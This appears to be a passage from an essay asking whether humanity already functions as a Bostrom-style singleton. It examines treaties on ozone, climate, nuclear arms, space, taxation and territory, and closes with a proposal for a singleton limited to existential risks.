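Luck may also have contributed to the success. In 1988 governments set out, again through WHO, to eradicate polio by 2000. They have since spent more than $20 billion and reduced cases by over 99 per cent, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, partly because the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination. An earlier campaign to eradicate malaria failed. If an ability has to be reliable, as Collins thinks, one success in three attempts is weak evidence that humanity is able to eradicate diseases, even in the loose sense.

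### The ozone layer and the climate

Protecting the ozone layer was harder in one way, because a country that kept making ozone-depleting chemicals could have taken customers from countries that had stopped. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this by banning its members from trading the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its market. Richer members have also paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. Twenty-four countries signed at first, and every country now belongs.

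About 99 per cent of ozone-depleting chemicals have been phased out, and the 2022 scientific assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The treaty relies on governments to catch violators within their own borders. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Others later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The treaty has no inspectors to send into factories, but the Chinese government sent its own, and emissions fell again.

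One clause comes close to giving the world a decision procedure. A two-thirds vote of the members, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries, can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the result binds those who voted against it. In practice the members have relied on consensus, so nobody knows what a large country would do if it lost an important vote.

Canada's conduct under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, suggests that humanity cannot hold its members to a joint decision as a singleton could. The treaty set binding emissions limits for rich countries, and a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave, and its environment minister said staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

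The Paris Agreement, under which each government sets its own target, has no such penalty. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, well above the limit governments had agreed on. The outlook was for more than 3°C when they adopted the agreement, but cheap solar panels may have contributed as much to the improvement as the agreement did. The United States, which had already decided to leave the Paris Agreement, announced in January 2026 that it would also leave the 1992 treaty under which it was adopted.

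### Nuclear weapons and outer space

Nuclear arms control is a real case of the arms-race game. Under the New START treaty, in force from 2011, Russia and the United States could each deploy no more than 1,550 long-range warheads. No higher authority could enforce the limit, so they monitored each other, and their inspectors made 328 visits to each other's bases. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023.

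The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea at first, but when the treaty ran out he said he wanted a better treaty. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The two countries could therefore go on restraining themselves without a treaty, but only if each can see what the other is doing. Without inspections, they have to rely mostly on satellites and spies.

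The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986. Two governments, in Washington and Moscow, made nearly all the cuts, some under treaties and some on their own. The other nuclear powers weren't parties to these treaties, and China's arsenal is growing.

Bostrom feared a race to colonise space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there or to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and as far as anyone knows no state has done either. The treaty explains little of the lack of territorial claims, because nobody has yet been able to hold territory on the Moon. The states most likely to gain that ability are already forming separate groups. More than 60 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which accept that companies may mine the Moon, while China and Russia plan their own base there.

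A smaller race has begun in Earth orbit. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, registers the radio frequencies and orbits that satellites use, largely in the order in which governments apply. By early 2026 the American company SpaceX had close to 10,000 satellites in orbit, about two-thirds of all working satellites. The union can't stop anyone from launching a satellite, even if it refuses to register it.

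### Preventing threats

In February 2025 astronomers briefly estimated a 3.1 per cent chance that an asteroid about 60 metres wide, which could have destroyed a city, would hit the Earth in 2032. A UN-backed network of observatories issued a warning, and a group of space agencies would have advised on a mission to deflect the asteroid, but neither body could have ordered one. The American space agency NASA might well have acted anyway, since it had changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. Better observations soon ruled out an impact in 2032.

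Threats from other people are harder to prevent. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The treaty still has no inspectors, so a state could probably do the same today.

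### Taxing the world

Humanity could be said to tax itself, since nearly everyone pays taxes to a state, but each government sets its own rates, and governments often lower them to compete for companies. A singleton would have to be able to end that competition to tax its domain effectively.

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to make multinational companies with revenues of at least €750 million pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company earns a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, it still owes €10 million, ignoring allowances. That country can collect the money itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country may, and if that fails, the other countries where the company operates may. A tax haven therefore gains little by refusing to collect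 the tax, since another country will. This is another fairly close match for Bostrom's self-enforcing code.

The code weakened when the United States, the largest economy, refused to follow it. In January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies from the top-up taxes that foreign governments could charge on profits earned outside their own borders. More than 140 countries and territories accepted a version of this exemption in January 2026. American companies still owe the minimum tax to countries that charge it on profits earned within their borders.

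A charge on ships' emissions would be closer to a true world tax, because a UN agency, the International Maritime Organization, would run the fund that received the money. Its members approved a draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. Large ships would have paid $100 or $380 for each tonne of emissions above set limits. Before the final vote in October, the United States threatened supporters of the charge with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. The members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, and no ship has paid the charge yet.

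The United Nations collects dues from its members. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, or roughly $3 for every $100,000 the world produces. Members owed the UN a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. A country that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the UN can't seize the money.

### Allocating territory

Since 1945 the UN Charter has forbidden states to take one another's territory by force. Conquest of whole countries has become rare, so the rule may have had some effect.

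Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council authorised the use of force, and by the end of February 1991 an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out. Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions in September 2022 and vetoed the Council's response. The General Assembly rejected the annexation by 143 votes to 5, but Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025. The law was the same in both cases, but Iraq had no veto or nuclear weapons, and a stronger state was willing to fight it.

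Courts can allocate territory when both states consent. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, and Thailand withdrew its soldiers. Thailand no longer accepts the court's jurisdiction over its border disputes, and it refused to take part when Cambodia turned to the court again in 2025 over other parts of the border. The two armies fought that July and again in December.

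The deep seabed is the largest area that most governments have agreed to manage through a single body. Under a 1982 treaty, the International Seabed Authority decides who may mine it, but the United States never joined. In April 2025 a mining company applied to the American government for permission to mine a part of the Pacific seabed that the Authority regards as its own to allocate. If the United States allows the mining, the Authority can protest, but it has no ships to send to stop it.

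### What leaving shows

A treaty that works can look much like a government, since people keep to rules under both that they would sometimes rather break. But states can leave most treaties by giving notice, whereas a Danish town can't opt out of Danish taxes that way.

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | One year | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
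| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Kyoto Protocol | One year, after the first three years | Canada, in 2012 |
| Paris Agreement | One year, after the first three years | United States, in 2020 and 2026 |

A legal right to leave matters less than whether anyone can stop a member from leaving when its departure would ruin a shared policy. The Soviet constitution let republics secede, but for most of the country's history Moscow would have stopped any republic that tried. A singleton might also let members leave an agreement it cared little about, such as one on fisheries. Nobody could stop the United States, the second-largest emitter of carbon dioxide, from leaving the Paris Agreement.

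The Montreal Protocol is the hardest case to classify, because leaving it would be so expensive that nobody has tried. But the cost comes from the other members separately refusing to trade with a country that leaves. If the United States, China and the European Union left together, they would take most of the market with them, and the trade ban would hurt the countries that stayed. The agreement is stable enough to perform some of the functions of a government, but it still depends on its largest members wanting it to continue.

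The campaign against smallpox supports the same conclusion, even though there was no treaty for a country to leave. When India stopped its campaign, WHO had to persuade it to reconsider. The successes therefore look like agreements among many agencies, and the failures tend to come when a powerful agency refuses to agree.

### Unable or unwilling?

Someone who thinks humanity is already a singleton can reply that these failures prove little, since a singleton need not use its abilities. Perhaps humanity could stop the planet from warming but prefers cheap energy. Collins counts unused abilities partly because this "prevents us from claiming inability when we simply lack will."

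Her point is a good one about blame. A government that could cut its emissions shouldn't excuse itself by saying that humanity is unable to act. But governments, companies and voters are the ones who lack the will. Humanity as a whole has not chosen inaction, because no body has ever been able to decide for everyone whether to let the planet warm.

Raising the stakes is another way to test whether a group is unwilling or unable to do something. Stemplowska suggests that a person is merely unwilling to do something if some conceivable incentive would move them to do it. If we multiply all the payoffs in the arms race by 100, the race leaves each bloc worse off by 100 instead of 1. But each bloc still does better by arming, whatever the other does (400 instead of 300, or 200 instead of 100), so both still arm. A world dictator who kept up an arms race for his own amusement would presumably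 stop once it harmed him enough. The blocs would not stop however large their losses became, as long as all the payoffs grew in proportion.

Real states are less helpless than this, because they can talk and will meet again. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed both superpowers how much they stood to lose. Within a year they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Higher stakes made the superpowers more careful but didn't give them a way to decide together how many weapons there should be, and the world's stockpile went on growing for more than twenty years.

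### A singleton for only a few dangers

A singleton might not have to control everything. A LessWrong commenter has proposed a "non-sovereign" one, which would deal only with dangers to humanity's survival and leave countries free to differ in other ways, or even to fight one another. The commenter's models are the European Union and the medieval Church, which received a tenth of peasants' incomes while Christian kings fought each other.

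The commenter imagines that every country contains people who care about such dangers and people who don't. Even if the careful people can't control the reckless ones in their own country, humanity could still be safe as long as everyone could see what the reckless were doing and other countries could help stop them. This would take monitoring and enforcement, and the commenter doubts that an independent tax matters much by comparison. That seems right, since an agency that found a laboratory breeding a deadly microbe would need access to the building far more urgently than tax revenue.

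The Church is a discouraging model. Most of the tithe went to local clergy and landowners, not to Rome. In 1296 Pope Boniface VIII forbade kings to tax the clergy without his consent. Philip IV of France responded by banning the export of gold and silver, which cut off much of the pope's income, and Boniface gave way the next year. A Church council in 1139 forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, but Christian armies went on using them for centuries. The European Union is much better at getting its members to follow its rules, but those members are at peace, and the commenter wanted an agency that could work between enemies.

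Governments once considered a plan much like the commenter's proposal. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. It would have had its own inspectors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States promised to give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

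If it had succeeded, the authority might have been the highest agency on nuclear matters only. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly cover that case, because it requires control over "major features" of the domain without specifying how many. Somebody would also have had to decide what counted as a nuclear matter. If the member states decided, they could have overruled the authority by narrowing its task, but if the authority decided, it could have widened the task whenever it liked.

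Enforcement raises a similar difficulty. An agency that dealt only with dangerous microbes would still have to get into laboratories that a nuclear-armed government wanted to keep closed. An agency that could force such a government to open its laboratories could probably force it to do other things, so the agency's founders would find it much harder to limit its power than its purpose.
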